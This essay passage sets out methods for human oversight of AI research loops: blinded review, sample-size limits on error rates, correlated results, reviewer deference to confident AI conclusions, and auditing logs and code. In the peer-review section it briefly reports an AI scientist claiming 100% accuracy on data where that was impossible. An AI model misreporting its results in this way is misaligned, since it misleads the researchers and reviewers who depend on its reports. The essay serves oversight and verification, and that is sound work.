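The simplest way to blind a loop's reviewers is to hide labels. A reviewer of a powder scan could receive the scan and a list of possible crystals, including known ones, without learning which crystal the loop was meant to make. Similarly, Zhang and Li's agents followed the data more closely when coded gene names kept them from knowing what answer to expect. Blinding protects only the interpretation and doesn't correct an instrument's offset.

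### How many results to check

Suppose a fraction p of a loop's results are wrong, and reviewers check n of them at random. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean review, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, then, the error rate is below about 3/n. This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles:

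| Checks with no errors found | Error rate is below | Same, if reviewers notice half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

The upper limit on the error rate is 3/(n × r), where n is the number of clean checks and r is the share of errors that reviewers catch. The planted errors give only a rough estimate of r. If reviewers catch eight out of ten, r could plausibly be as low as 44%, and 30 clean checks would then show only that the error rate is below about 23%. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

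Finding one error doesn't ruin the calculation. The limit rises to about 4.7/n, which is 16% for 30 checks and 1.6% for 300.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Statements from the same report often share a dataset and a line of reasoning, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Kosmos's 102 statements came from three reports, about 34 from each. If errors within a report had a correlation of just 0.05 (an invented figure), the 102 statements would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. A few results from each of many runs are therefore more informative than the same number from a few runs. When the team changes the model or the instrument, it has to start counting results again from zero.

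### Cost and delay

People can keep up with a machine, contrary to the most common objection, because the required number of checks hardly depends on how much the loop produces. Three hundred random checks give the same limit for 10,000 results as for a million. At an hour each, 30 checks would take one person less than a week and 300 about eight weeks.

Reviewers can also expose a bad loop quickly. If a fifth of its statements are wrong, as with Kosmos, careful reviewers who check ten have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. A team needs hundreds of checks only if it wants to claim a very low error rate.

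Replication in another laboratory is slow and expensive. The SCORE programme, which ran for years, began replications of 198 papers and completed 164. A team should reserve replication for claims that other work will depend on, plus a few chosen at random. The AI can keep proposing and testing hypotheses in the meantime if it marks the results awaiting replication as provisional. Some delay is unavoidable where a false result would be dangerous, for instance before a drug reaches patients.

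### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A reviewer who sees a confident, well-written conclusion may simply accept it. Suppose a reviewer would catch 80% of errors without seeing the AI's conclusion, but accepts half of those errors after seeing it. The reviewer then catches only 40% of errors, and the upper limit on the error rate after 30 checks that find no errors rises from 12.5% to 25%, although the review looks just as thorough.

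Showing reviewers the raw data before the loop's conclusion should help, because they commit to their own answer first. A team can test this by giving the same planted errors to two groups and showing one of them the loop's conclusion first. If that group catches fewer errors, the difference is the number it missed by deferring to the loop.

People don't always defer to AI. In Queen and colleagues' study, one participant disputed an error that the audit agent had reported, citing a figure as evidence, and the agent withdrew its claim.

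### Weak papers and peer review

Peer review may not be a sufficient check. Undark reports that reviewers for a conference accepted three of four papers by the AI system Carl without knowing that an AI had written them, though people had helped to varying degrees. Acceptance doesn't show that the papers were weak. But the same article describes an AI scientist that reported 100% accuracy on data where the researchers had made this impossible. A referee who saw only the finished paper would have had little chance of discovering why it had reported that figure.

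Ordinary peer review lacks most of the features that make held-out review informative. The author chooses which results to submit, so referees don't see the failures, and nobody measures how many errors the referees miss. Nihar Shah, one of the researchers who found the undisclosed data, proposes that journals and conferences audit the logs and code of AI-generated research.

### Experts who share the field's mistakes

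The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers learned from the same textbooks as the model. If a whole field misreads a certain kind of measurement, its experts will approve the loop's misreading instead of counting it as an error. Planted errors can't test for this, so the 3/n limit applies only to errors that the reviewers can recognise.

Adding a reviewer from a neighbouring field, or one who prefers a different technique, makes a shared blind spot less likely. Where the doubt concerns the measurement itself, another experiment is usually better than another opinion. One of the student teams using AutoDiscovery found a possible example in battery research. Researchers routinely run diagnostic tests on lithium-ion cells to see how they are ageing, and the team found signs in the data that the tests themselves might speed up the ageing. So far this is only a correlation. Further review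 of the same data might not settle the question, but a laboratory could take identical cells, test some often and others rarely, and compare their remaining capacity.
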